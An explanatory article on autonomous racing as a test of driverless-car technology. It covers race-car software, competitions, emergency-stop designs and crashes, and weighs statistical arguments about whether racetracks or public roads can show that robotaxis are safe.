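# Autonomous racing as a test of driverless-car technology: what closed circuits, simulation and weather allow

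## How driverless cars are tested, and what autonomous racing is

Autonomous racing is motor sport in which software does all the driving. The cars run with nobody aboard on closed tracks (circuits or sites shut to the public during the event). They range from one-tenth-scale models to full-size single-seaters that have lapped ovals at 275 km/h. Most teams come from universities, and many race to study autonomous vehicles (AVs), whose software does all the driving within stated conditions. Their research is mostly about AVs that will share public roads with other users.

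Driverless cars need software with the same general structure on a closed circuit as on the road. *Autonomous Vehicles on the Edge* (Betz, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), a survey of racing research, divides this software into perception, planning and control, a division common across robotics. According to the survey, the demands of race cars and passenger cars differ too much for a complete set of driving software to be transferred from one to the other, though individual algorithms can be.

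### From sensor to brake pedal

*Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that a team from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) raced in Abu Dhabi in 2024, in enough detail to trace how the software responds when the car ahead brakes.

The first step is perception. The car carries lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. TUM's raw cloud held about 200,000 points. The neural network that detects other cars takes a fixed input of about 4,000, so filters first remove dust, reflections and everything beyond the edge of the track. The network takes 19.8 milliseconds, during which a car at 70 metres per second (252 km/h) travels about 1.4 metres. A simpler method, which groups neighbouring points into clusters, runs alongside it as a second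 check. Radar measures speed directly and covers the lidar's blind spots caused by the car's rear wing. A tracking program merges these detections over time into a running estimate of the other car's position and speed. When the other car brakes, this first shows up as a fall in its estimated speed. TUM's system could track cars up to 200 metres away.

The software must also estimate the position and motion of its own car, a task called localisation. It uses GNSS (satellite positioning, such as GPS), motion sensors, wheel speeds and an optical speed sensor. Satellite reception failed on several stretches of the Abu Dhabi circuit, so the team also matched live lidar and radar readings against a three-dimensional map of the track that it had made beforehand. The software combines all these measurements with a Kalman filter, a standard method that gives less weight to the more uncertain ones.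 Localisation is harder at higher speeds. Betz and colleagues cite tests on an earlier full-size race car in which the average sideways error in position grew from 0.1 metres at 60 km/h to 1.48 metres at 200 km/h.

Next the software predicts where the braking car is about to be, and a planner looks for a trajectory that avoids it: a path together with a speed at every point along it. Any trajectory has to respect the grip available. TUM's engineers divided the circuit into cells and gave each cell a multiplier, so that the greatest acceleration or braking the planner may assume there is

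$$a_{\max} = \theta \, \tilde{a}_{\max}$$

where $\tilde{a}_{\max}$ is what a model of the car allows at its current speed and $\theta$ is the multiplier for that patch of track. Some invented round numbers show why this matters. If the model allows steady braking at 20 m/s², a car at 70 m/s needs about 122 metres to stop, by the formula $v^2/2a$. With $\theta = 0.8$ the planner may count on only 16 m/s², and the distance grows to about 153 metres. (On a real race car the limit also changes with speed, because the airflow presses the car onto the track.) The planner penalises or discards trajectories that ask for more grip than the cell offers. It produces two results each time, a target trajectory and an emergency one.

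Control software turns the chosen trajectory into movement. A tracking controller calculates the correction needed to keep the car on the trajectory, and lower-level controllers convert that correction into steering, throttle and brake commands. A final program, which the team calls the vehicle gate, forwards the commands to the car and can overwrite them in a severe emergency. Hydraulics then apply the brakes. Another program monitors every module so that the car can react if one fails.

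A robotaxi behind a braking van goes through much the same chain of steps, more slowly and with many more objects in the point cloud. But one of TUM's shortcuts, deleting every lidar point beyond the edge of the track, would be dangerous on a street, where points beyond the kerb may come from a child about to step off it.

### Operational design domain and Level 4

A driverless system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which its makers designed it to work. The ODD is central to the scale that SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, uses to grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 4 system does all the driving within its ODD. If something goes wrong, it must bring the car to a safe state without a human standing by to take over. A Level 5 system is not limited to an ODD.

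Level 4 therefore does not specify how large the ODD must be. A robotaxi that serves one mapped district qualifies, and so does a race car that can lap one circuit. In the Abu Dhabi races, officials could send electronic flags that every car had to obey, but Hoffmann and colleagues note that teams could intervene from their own base station only during testing.

A race car's ODD is narrow in most respects, but it includes much higher speeds than any robotaxi's. Betz and colleagues describe a racetrack as a single lane between an inner and an outer boundary, with run-off areas of grass, gravel or tarmac and then a wall. The only other road users are race cars, all travelling in the same direction, and a team can map the track to the centimetre before the event. There are no junctions or traffic lights, so a car can win races without any software for handling them. However, distant walls and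 a lack of landmarks make it harder for the software to work out the car's position.

### Where tests take place

Developers usually start where a failure costs least and move towards the public road. At each step another part of the test becomes real.

| Setting | What is real | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation (software-in-the-loop) | The driving software, on ordinary computers | The car, the sensor readings and the world |
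| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software plus the car's own computer or other physical parts | The road, the traffic and usually the car's motion |
| Scale model | A small moving car with working sensors | Full size, weight and speed |
| Closed track | The full-size car, the surface and the weather | Public traffic; testers stage every encounter |
| Public road | Everything | Nothing, but testers no longer choose what happens |

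"Closed track" can mean either a racetrack or a proving ground, which is a closed site built for vehicle tests, often with junctions, signs and dummy pedestrians. Engineers use proving grounds to run scenarios, which are defined traffic situations with parameters, such as a pedestrian who steps out after a set delay. An objection to racetracks may therefore apply much less to proving grounds.

Some methods fit more than one row of the table. In mixed-reality testing, a real car drives on a real track while its software receives simulated road users. A digital twin is a simulated copy of a particular car or place, built from measurements of it. All simulators simplify, and Charles, Maghsoumi and Fallah (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Racing*, list sensor noise and the contact between tyre and road among the things simulators often fail to capture.

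The first season of the Indy Autonomous Challenge (IAC), a US-based series for university teams, followed the usual order of testing. Teams began with simulated driving tasks, then competed in a simulated race in June 2021, with eight cars at a time in the semi-finals. Nine teams then acquired real cars. The organisers had planned to race ten of these cars together at the Indianapolis Motor Speedway that October, but held solo timed laps and an obstacle-avoidance test instead.

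### The competitions

Driverless competition began off the racetrack, with prizes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, for vehicles that could cross desert without a driver. None finished the course in 2004. *High-Speed Driverless Racing* (Gan and Labi, 2026) recounts that a Stanford University team under Sebastian Thrun won in 2005, on a route with tunnels and sharp turns. DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge, at George Air Force Base in California, required vehicles to follow traffic rules, merge and avoid obstacles over a 60-mile urban course. That was much closer to a proving ground than to a racetrack, but the series that followed mostly moved towards higher speeds and simpler surroundings.

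Roborace, which the entrepreneur Denis Sverdlov founded in 2015, built full-size electric race cars. Two of its driverless cars raced each other in Spain in 2019. Seven teams took part in its second trial season, in 2020 and 2021, which combined real driving with virtual elements. Roborace's owner, the electric-van company Arrival, abandoned the programme in 2022.

RoboRacer is unrelated to Roborace, Sverdlov's full-size series, despite the similar name. It was called F1TENTH until recently because its cars are about one-tenth of full size. Charles and colleagues describe the usual car as a hobby-car chassis fitted with a lidar that scans in a single plane, cameras and a small onboard computer. Gan and Labi confuse the two competitions, giving the history of Sverdlov's series under the heading "RoboRacer". Anyone who uses their history should keep the two apart, since evidence from model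 cars and full-size cars belongs in different rows of the table.

In Formula Student Driverless, a European competition, students build the car as well as the software. Blue cones mark the left edge of the track and yellow cones the right, and the software has to tell them apart. Judges also score design, costs and a business plan, according to Gan and Labi, so the overall winner may not have the best driving software.

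The IAC grew out of an effort that the Indianapolis nonprofit Energy Systems Network started in 2019. Every team uses the same type of car, made by the Italian manufacturer Dallara. The IAC raced mainly on ovals in its first years. Its best-known format, which dates from 2022, is a passing competition between two cars, which is more orderly than an open race. The defender holds a set speed while the attacker tries to overtake. They then swap roles and repeat at higher speeds until one of them fails.

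The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) held a four-car final at the Yas Marina Circuit in April 2024. A technology council of the United Arab Emirates organises the league. Eight teams had entered for a share of 2.25 million dollars. TUM won, and won again in November 2025, when the field had grown to eleven teams.

### Racing in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the IAC ran in Las Vegas and, on 24 July, at Laguna Seca in California, a road course with a steep, twisting descent called the Corkscrew. Caltech, which entered the newest team, counted eight cars, which ran against the clock rather than each other. PoliMOVE-MSU, a joint team from Milan and Michigan State, won with a lap of 1:29.790, less than a second ahead of Purdue's best. Two teams spun at the Corkscrew in qualifying, according to the winners' adviser, quoted by Michigan State University (2025).

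The series returned to Laguna Seca on 3 September 2026 and held its passing competition on a road course for the first time. Purdue won the time trial in 1:27.731, which Purdue University's *Purdue AI Racing team sets track record at Laguna Seca* describes as the first autonomous lap there under 1:28. The time was about two seconds faster than the previous year's winning lap. Unimore Racing, from the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, beat Purdue in the passing final. Fox News' *Driverless racing goes global. Will fans care?* (2026) lists nine teams as scheduled to compete, but Il Sole 24 Ore's *High-tech mobility* reports eight competing.

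Two days later, five A2RL cars raced over twelve laps at Imola in Italy, the league's first multi-car race away from Yas Marina. Kinetiz, a team from Singapore and the Emirates, started fourth and won. *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit* (Maher, 2026) reports that the cars were by then a few seconds off human pace. Although the race took place on a real track, Euronews' *Can AI race like a human?* (2026) describes it as a competition that teams fight largely through programming and simulator sessions.

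Smaller series were also running in 2026. RoboRacer held its 28th international competition in Detroit in June (Purdue University, *Purdue team places 7th in maiden entry at 28th International RoboRacer Competition*, 2026), and student-built driverless go-karts raced at Purdue in May in the Autonomous Karting Series. Gan and Labi, writing in April 2026, treat Formula Student Driverless as still active. Of the series described here, only Roborace and the DARPA challenges had ended.

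### One car for every team

Hoffmann and colleagues describe the EAV24, the car used in A2RL's first season. It is based on the Dallara SF23, the single-seater from Japan's Super Formula championship, and has a 550-horsepower turbocharged two-litre engine, carbon brakes and slick tyres. A computer with a 16-core processor and a high-end graphics card occupies the driver's space. Three lidars, four radars and seven cameras cover the surroundings, and a high-precision GNSS receiver with built-in motion sensors helps to locate the car.

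The teams supplied the software for cars provided by the organisers. Nobody from a team could touch the car during an official session, and every session began on cold tyres, so the software had to adjust without help as the tyres warmed and their grip changed. Teams also had to decide how to use the sensors. TUM's system detected other cars from lidar and radar data, although the car also carried seven cameras.

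When teams use the same hardware, differences in their results come mostly from their software. Research on driverless cars seldom allows such a clean comparison, because the companies that build them generally use different vehicles and sensors as well as different code. But the racing comparison is based on very little driving. In the 2024 time trial, each team had three sessions of two full laps, and the final lasted seven laps.

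## The case for testing on racetracks

People who race driverless cars argue that difficult situations come up often on a track and that mistakes there are tolerable. Wischnewski, Geisslinger and colleagues (2022), in *Indy Autonomous Challenge*, gave TUM's version of this argument before the team's first IAC event. On public roads, harder situations come up less often, so a test car spends most of its time on driving it can already do, and its developers would need hundreds of millions of kilometres to demonstrate that it is safe. On a track, rivals meet without lane markings or traffic lights, so the software has to predict another car's path from its past movement alone. Wischnewski and colleagues compare this with construction sites, the arrival of an emergency vehicle, or a driver who breaks the rules. Race cars also have to brake and swerve repeatedly at the handling limit, where the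 tyres can give no more force.

Others make the argument more boldly. Madhur Behl, a computer scientist who leads the University of Virginia's racing team, calls racing a "crucible" in an essay the university published in 2024. Behl argues that a system that works reliably in such extreme conditions has a buffer in ordinary traffic. Gan and Labi quote Faisal Al Bannai, who advises the president of the United Arab Emirates on advanced technology, as saying autonomous racing "accelerates the evolution of autonomous technology in the most demanding conditions possible". They add that A2RL's website lists passenger transport and logistics among the eventual uses. Behl's buffer exists only if racing skill helps in everyday driving, and *DeepRacing* (2020), a paper on software that learns to drive time trials, left that question to later research.

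### A crash that hurts nobody

A driverless race car has nobody inside it or near it on the track. If its software fails, the car slides across the run-off or hits a barrier, and the team pays for the repairs. Teams can therefore attempt manoeuvres that no authority would permit around the public. TUM's car reached 266 km/h while overtaking at Las Vegas in January 2022, according to *TUM autonomous motorsport* (Betz, Betz and colleagues, 2022). The team's semi-final opponent crashed that day, and TUM's car spun in the final. Both cars were empty, and TUM's engineers could work out from their data why theirs had spun.

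The argument doesn't apply in the pit lane, where people may be standing near the cars. The software that the Modena team raced in A2RL's second season therefore has a separate, permanently slow setting for the pit lane (Lambertini, Pini and colleagues, 2026, *Mission Performance*).

Crashes are also expensive. Wischnewski and colleagues warn that even a small error in a team's assumptions about its car can lead to a spin, a collision with the barriers and long repairs. Organisers and teams therefore work hard to prevent crashes, even though they hurt nobody.

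### Flags, and a ban on helping the car

The officials who run the event, known as race control, send flags by radio, and every car must obey them. *HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) lists what the flags meant in the IAC's first seasons, and Lambertini and colleagues give the meanings for A2RL.

| Series | Flag | What the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| IAC | Yellow | Stay below 105 km/h on the track and 56 km/h in the pit lane |
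| IAC | Black | Return to the pits |
| IAC | Red | Stop immediately |
| IAC | Purple | Switch off the engine, for example after a spin |
| A2RL | Pit out | Begin slow reconnaissance laps, with the leader at no more than 100 km/h |
| A2RL | Green | Race with no speed limit, overtaking allowed |
| A2RL | Yellow | Stay below 80 km/h after an incident |

The limits change from season to season. *Minimalistic Autonomous Stack for High-Speed Time-Trial Racing* (Ali, Jardali and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that Indiana University ran at Indianapolis in September 2024, which slowed the car to 129 km/h under a yellow flag. Race control could also send a flag to a single car to bring it into the pits or stop it.

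The IAC's early passing matches had further rules to keep the cars apart. The defender had to stay on the inside of the track and hold its speed to within 5%. After a pass, the leading car needed a gap of at least 30 metres before it could move back across.

In A2RL events, teams may not send any command to the car from the moment it leaves the pit lane until it returns. The IAC's ban has been looser. Harder and colleagues report that teams could not send active control commands during a race, but could still order an emergency stop. The rules that Indiana raced under also allowed a team to raise the car's maximum speed in steps before it reached the start-finish line. Without a ban, an engineer could slow the car before a difficult corner, and a good result would reflect the engineer's judgement as well as the software's performance.

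A race car has to be able to stop without help, because control from outside depends on radio, which has gaps. Gan and Labi write that several teams have lost the link to their cars, with collisions as a result. Virginia's car tolerated 25 seconds without a signal from race control, or 10 seconds without one from its own team, before it stopped itself. At 40 metres per second, which Harder and colleagues treat as a typical racing speed, the car covers a kilometre in 25 seconds. It reacted much sooner to a loss of satellite positioning, beginning to stop after half a second, or 20 metres, without an update.

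### Three ways to stop

TUM's software has three emergency responses, which differ in how much of the system must still be working. In a safe stop, the car slows to a halt while the planner keeps calculating new trajectories, so it can still steer around obstacles. TUM uses this when there is a real fault but the main functions still work well enough to drive the car.

In an emergency stop, the car no longer follows new plans and brakes as hard as it can along the planner's last safe emergency trajectory. In TUM's 2021 software, this trajectory kept to the car's existing path and used all the tyres' grip.

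The last response is the hard emergency, for when the software can no longer drive safely at all. The car applies all its brakes and straightens the steering. This requires almost no working systems, but the car can't steer around obstacles.

Harder and colleagues explain that Virginia's team avoided braking as hard as possible for every fault because wheels that lock at high speed can immediately lose traction and send the car into a spin. The software's first option is to set the target speed to zero and let the normal speed controller stop the car. If that controller has failed, a monitoring program sends a moderate brake command itself. The team shuts off the engine only when the software can no longer send commands to the brakes.

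A crash by Indiana's team shows how crude a car's emergency response can be. According to Ali and colleagues, the software that passes messages between programs froze intermittently, which delayed a counter that the car's low-level controller used to check that the main computer was running. The controller switched to its emergency mode, applied the brakes and locked the steering at its last angle. The car was just leaving the second turn at Indianapolis, and it crashed.

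TUM's choice to brake with the wheels straight would work better there, except in the middle of a bend. On a circuit, the worst result of either choice is a damaged car. On a two-lane road, a car that brakes with its wheels straight in a bend may cross into oncoming traffic, so a road vehicle needs a last resort that still steers, which teams can put off developing while they test on a racetrack.

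### TUM's order of track tests

For the 2024 season, TUM ordered its tests to keep each new risk small. The team rehearsed the whole plan in simulation before every test day. On the track, it began with anti-lock braking, which eases the brakes when a wheel starts to lock, and traction control, which curbs wheelspin under power. Hoffmann and colleagues call these a safety net for the later, faster driving.

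Testing the two systems was dangerous because the engineers had to provoke the slides that the systems were supposed to catch. In *Longitudinal Control for Autonomous Racing with Combustion Engine Vehicles*, Pitschi, Sagmeister and colleagues (2025) describe first testing the anti-lock system at low speed, with the brakes balanced so that the front wheels would lock before the rear ones. This protected the car if the new program failed completely, because a car with locked front wheels stops responding to the steering but keeps pointing forwards, while locked rear wheels can spin it round. Once the program worked, the team gradually raised the speed and moved more of the braking to the rear.

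The engineers then turned to traction control, starting on straights, where a car that loses grip has room to recover. Next they had the car accelerate hard out of corners with large run-off areas, where a mistake would send it across empty ground before it reached a barrier.

With the safety net in place, TUM looked for the car's limits. The engineers raised the target acceleration in increments, starting with slow corners and corners with plenty of run-off. Slow corners are safer because the energy in a crash rises with the square of the speed, so a car that leaves the track at 100 km/h has a quarter of the energy it would have at 200. For each test, the team set a cautious limit based on the cornering forces the car had already reached at different tyre temperatures, so that it wouldn't need more grip than cold tyres could provide. In the hardest corners, the team raised the limit one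 corner at a time, using the map of grip multipliers.

The step size was a compromise because, as Hoffmann and colleagues write, steps that are too small waste track time and ones that are too large can lead to losing the car.

TUM tested with other cars last. Its car and those of other teams first overtook on separate lines, at gradually rising speeds. Since their paths did not cross, a car that failed to detect its neighbour would probably not hit it, and the team could record real data for its perception software. The cars then practised overtaking on the same line, where the car behind had to detect the one ahead, predict its movement and steer around it. They again started at lower speeds, so that early mistakes would have comparatively mild consequences.

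Despite this careful order, TUM's car crashed during the competition's attack-and-defend event. The software predicted that the car in front would aim for the innermost point of a corner, and planned to follow it through turns 6 and 7. The other car braked earlier than predicted and TUM's car hit it. The tests had shown that the software could find and pass another car, but not that it could anticipate a rival that was racing. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that predicting a single trajectory for each opponent is not enough, and noted that the opponents in their simulations had all run TUM's own software. The team simulated many more overtaking situations before the final, which it won with a pass into turn 5.

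### Why repeated laps help

A circuit brings the car back to the same corner every minute or two, so engineers can change one thing and see its effect. On the first lap of its competition run at Indianapolis, Indiana's car travelled at 50 metres per second and strayed up to 1 metre to one side of its planned path and 0.6 metres to the other. By the third lap, at 56 metres per second, it strayed up to 1.4 and 0.8 metres. Since the corners were the same and no traffic interfered, the higher speed is the likely cause, though the tyres and the car's temperature also change during a run.

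Software can use the repetition too. Modena's system divides the track into sectors and takes measurements 20 times a second, such as the distance from the planned path, which is usually limited to one metre. If the car stays below 90% of a limit, the system pushes it slightly harder in that sector on the next lap. If the car exceeds the limit, the system reverses half of the last increase. Lambertini and colleagues used this in place of an engineer on the radio, which the rules forbid. The method works because each lap repeats the same corners with much the same grip, whereas developers testing on public roads seldom get the same encounter twice.

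### What competition adds

A proving ground can also offer empty tarmac and repeated runs, but it gives no reason to go faster. Hoffmann and colleagues stress that racing penalises excessive caution. Software that brakes whenever it is unsure may finish a safety test without a collision and still be useless in traffic, but it would soon lose one of the IAC's passing matches. Reckless software would not win either, since a wrecked car does not finish. TUM's engineers say they followed the motto that to finish first, you first have to finish, when choosing their speed for the 2021 final at Indianapolis.

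But how much risk is worth taking in a race depends on the rules, and a road developer would set that level very differently. In TUM's spin at Las Vegas, for example, reflections delayed the processing of lidar data by 200 milliseconds as the rival passed on the outside. The tracking program could no longer match the new measurements to the car it had been following, so it registered a second car and kept the first. The first car's estimated position then drifted across the track until it overlapped TUM's own. The planner swerved to avoid this nonexistent car. It also assumed the grip available in a banked left-hand turn, when it was turning right on a straight that sloped the other way. The rear tyres lost grip and TUM's car spun.

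Betz and colleagues write that the team already knew about all of these weaknesses and had accepted them for the sake of other performance goals. This may have been reasonable with a trophy at stake and nobody in the car, but it is a poor model for a robotaxi company. The pressure to win therefore exposes faults but also gives teams reasons to accept them.

Racing identical cars, which Behl calls a "battle of algorithms", allows a fair comparison. It also means that a fault in one car can alert every team to the same problem, an advantage the teams mention less often. During practice at Indianapolis in 2021, TUM's car entered a corner at 220 km/h and spun through a full circle. Betz and colleagues traced the spin to two causes. A new turbocharger setting had made the throttle swing back and forth, and the satellite position had dropped out briefly and then returned with a jump, which caused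 the controller to add steering. Another team, PoliMOVE, had a similar spin. The organisers then changed the turbocharger settings on every car and adjusted the wings and suspension to give the rear tyres more grip.

Giovanni Pau, who runs a racing team at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, argues in *Why Racing is the Ultimate Testbed for Autonomous Tech* that racing teaches autonomous systems to fail safely. Failure in a race is public and immediate, he says, but it happens where people manage the risk and record the outcome. Spectators see the crash but learn its cause only if the team publishes it, as TUM did for its spins and its collision. Ali and colleagues published an explanation of their crash along with the vehicle's message logs. A developer of road vehicles could learn more from these explanations and logs than from watching the race.

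### Which failures a track produces

A protected setting permits failure, but it does not make the failures representative of those on a road. Suppose that situation $i$ comes up $f_i$ times in a million kilometres of road driving, and that the software fails in it with probability $p_i$. The number of failures to expect in a million kilometres is

$$R = \sum_i f_i \, p_i$$

An example with invented numbers shows what racing can contribute. Suppose that a car has to swerve at the handling limit once in a million kilometres, and that its software gets the swerve wrong one time in ten. Swerves then cause an expected 0.1 failures per million kilometres. If the car also crosses a million junctions over that distance and fails at one in ten million, junctions add another 0.1. If racing experience reduces the failures in swerving to one in a hundred, the total falls from 0.2 to 0.11. This is a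 large improvement, provided the skill carries over to a road car. But the team has learned nothing about junctions, and it cannot calculate the total without knowing how often each situation occurs on the road.

Wischnewski and colleagues do not give those frequencies. Their diagram of how racing and road testing differ is qualitative and not based on data. The early IAC races also had less of the unpredictable interaction they hoped for. A defending car that holds a set speed and line is easier to predict than most drivers on a motorway slip road. A2RL's four-car final came closer to the interaction they wanted.

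A phantom car caused by a processing delay should worry developers of road vehicles, whereas the banking that turned TUM's swerve into a spin is mostly a problem on ovals. Engineers can study the phantom on a track and fix it, but they can't learn there how often phantoms would appear among parked vans and wet hedges.

Supporters of racetrack testing have a good reply to the objection that races don't represent ordinary driving. They propose racing as a way to develop the technology and have never claimed that it certifies a car as safe. Wischnewski and colleagues say that racing can complement tests in ordinary traffic and on proving grounds. They admit that it leaves out cyclists, pedestrians and usually bad weather, but they count the narrow operational design domain (ODD) as an advantage because it gives a university team a manageable place to start. Developers can choose the conditions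 for such tests, so the objection limits what anyone may conclude from a race but is not a reason to avoid holding one.

Some writers make a stronger case for racing. Pau writes that systems which perform safely at the edge of performance "earn the right to be trusted" in work that protects lives. Gan and Labi make the strongest claim, that racing plays a vital role in assuring the safety of AVs and that "every accident-free race event is evidence of AV systems' reliability". They hope that such races will ease the concerns of regulators and the public and so speed up AV adoption. Similarly, Behl writes that organisers raced early motor cars to win over a doubtful public.

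An accident-free race is very weak evidence of reliability. A2RL's seven-lap final in 2024 gave each car roughly a quarter of an hour of driving, and the distance covered in that time is negligible compared with the crash-free distances that statisticians ask for. Anyone who counts clean races in favour of the technology must also count the others against it, including those with the collisions after lost radio links that Gan and Labi themselves describe. The software that wins at Yas Marina also differs from the software that drives a robotaxi, so a clean race there should not reassure spectators about robotaxis.

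Gan and Labi are more careful in their closing chapter, where they say that the difference between racetracks and roads limits how directly the lessons translate, and that competitors on a track do not cooperate as road users often do. These caveats are hard to reconcile with the claim about accident-free races, and are better supported. Gan and Labi also disclose that Labi directed Purdue's first IAC team and hosts a series for driverless karts. This involvement gives them knowledge of the sport that outsiders lack, but also a stake in how regulators see it.

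## The case that road safety can only be shown on public roads

In the United States, someone dies on the roads about once in every 90 million miles of driving. Even a dangerous car can go a long way without killing anyone, so a short record without deaths does not show that it is safe. Some safety researchers conclude that only a long record in ordinary traffic can show how often a driverless car hurts people.

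Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety before a car goes on sale. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, adds that regulators will have to estimate safety in other ways, but that "widespread deployment will be the true test". On this view, simulation and closed tracks may help to justify letting a car onto the road, but only counting deaths once it is in wide use can show whether it kills fewer people than human drivers do. This does not mean that a developer can make a car safe just by driving it until the faults run out.

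### How many miles without a death

Suppose that a car's driving leads to deaths at a rate of $R$ per mile. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is $1-R$, and the chance of getting through $N$ miles is $(1-R)^N$, which for a very small $R$ is almost exactly $e^{-RN}$. A tester who has driven $N$ clean miles can rule out the rate $R$ with confidence $C$ if a car that bad would have had only a $1-C$ chance of such a run. Setting $e^{-RN}$ equal to $1-C$ gives

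$$N = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{R}$$

For 95% confidence, the required distance is almost exactly three divided by the death rate. Kalra and Paddock used the US rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Newer figures from the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), put the rate at 1.10 for the whole of 2025 (NHTSA, 2026). The agency's latest estimate, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* of 10 November 2026, is 1.02 for January to June 2026. The full-year rate may be higher, as it was in 2025, when the first-half rate was 1.05. The table converts each distance into laps of the 5.281 km Yas Marina circuit, and adds the injury and crash rates that Kalra and Paddock used.

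| What the tester wants to rule out | US rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed (95% confidence) | Laps of Yas Marina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths at the 2013 rate | 1.09 | 275 million | 84 million |
| Deaths at the 2025 rate | 1.10 | 272 million | 83 million |
| Deaths at the rate for early 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million | 90 million |
| Reported injuries at the 2013 rate | 77 | 3.9 million | 1.2 million |
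| Reported crashes at the 2013 rate | 190 | 1.6 million | 480,000 |

Safer roads make the test longer, because the driverless car must then beat a lower rate. The table also shows that road testing is much more practical for injuries than for deaths. A modest fleet can cover four million miles in a few months.

These distances are minimums, because they assume that nothing goes wrong. If one person dies during the test, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a tester would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%. At the 2013 rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the fleet of 100 cars.

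### What sixty clean laps are worth

The formula gives a way to check Gan and Labi's claim that every accident-free race is evidence of reliability. Suppose five cars each complete twelve clean laps of Yas Marina, 60 laps in all. Suppose also, very generously, that a racing lap is as good a test as driving the same distance on a public road, and that any crash bad enough to have killed someone counts as a death.

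If the cars cover 317 km (197 miles) in a race without a fatal crash, their rate could still be as high as one fatal crash every 66 miles, at 95% confidence (three divided by 197). Reaching 275 million miles would take about 1.4 million such races in a row without a fatal crash.

Software as safe as the average American driver would get through the 60 laps without a fatal crash more than 99.999% of the time. Software a thousand times as deadly would do so 99.8% of the time. Since both would almost always produce a clean race, seeing one should hardly change a spectator's mind about which kind of software was driving. Gan and Labi are right that a clean race is evidence, because a safe car is slightly more likely to produce one, but here it shifts the odds by only about a fifth of one per cent.

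Gan and Labi also argue that watching several cars lap at 150 mph without incident affects observers far more than watching one car at 75 mph on a manufacturer's test track. That is probably true of spectators, and it is a reason to be wary of their impressions, since the formula includes distance but not speed.

### Surprises that nobody has thought of

The other main argument for public roads is that they present situations no test designer would have thought of. Someone has to devise every situation in a staged test, whether on a proving ground or in mixed reality, so a car that handles all of them may still fail in one that nobody anticipated.

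Philip Koopman (2018), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, used a worked example to show why the number of such situations matters. In his example, two cars each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. Each car's developer tests it for a billion miles and repairs every fault that turns up.

Suppose two driverless cars each meet a dangerous surprise about once every million miles, and each is tested for a billion miles. The first car is vulnerable to 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. Its developer sees every kind about ten times and, with luck, can fix them all. The second car is vulnerable to 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles. It also has about a thousand surprises during the test, but almost every one is of a new kind, so its developer sees only 1% of the kinds that exist. Fixing all of those raises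 the distance between surprises from one million miles to 1.01 million.

Statisticians call a distribution like the second car's heavy-tailed because events that are individually very rare together make up much of the total. Koopman argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that if real roads are like this, developers may be unable to make a car safe by driving it and fixing each failure. Koopman's later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares the problem to learning about a lottery from a sample of tickets. The sample is unlikely to include the grand prize, the most important fact about the lottery. Severe crashes are similarly rare but important.

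Nobody knows how heavy the tail is for a given car, and Koopman's numbers are illustrative. If they are anywhere near right, they also weaken the case for road testing, at least as a way to find faults. Koopman accepts this. According to its abstract, his 2022 talk *Autonomous Vehicles and Software Safety Engineering* explains why "brute force road testing won't ensure safety".

However, the example supports road testing as a way to measure safety. The second developer learns almost nothing about which surprises remain, but has counted about a thousand of them and so knows their overall rate to within about 6%. The count includes surprises nobody predicted, in the proportions in which they really occur, so a staged test can't measure that rate, however many surprises its designer lists.

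Races are slightly better than scripted tests at exposing unexpected problems, because nobody scripts them completely. The turbocharger problem that helped to spin TUM's car at Indianapolis in 2021, for example, was not on anyone's list of scenarios. But a team could discover every problem that occurs on racetracks and still not have encountered a horse, a flooded underpass or a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

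### The record of driverless taxis

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, the largest test fleet was Google's, with 55 cars and about 1.3 million miles of automated driving, nearly always with a trained operator at the wheel. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That was up from 220.6 million three months earlier, an increase of nearly four million miles a week. Gan and Labi, writing in April 2026, say only that "anecdotal evidence suggests" driverless taxis are operating in these cities.

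Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

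The first row implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo (2026), in a post of 24 September, also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. The improvement is smallest for front-to-rear collisions, where injuries fell by 48%. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, including those in which another driver hits a stationary taxi, which software has limited ability to prevent.

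These are Waymo's figures about its own product, but outsiders can check much of the work. The company publishes its mileage and a list of crashes, which it must also report to NHTSA. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by its staff, including Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which covered the first 56.7 million miles.

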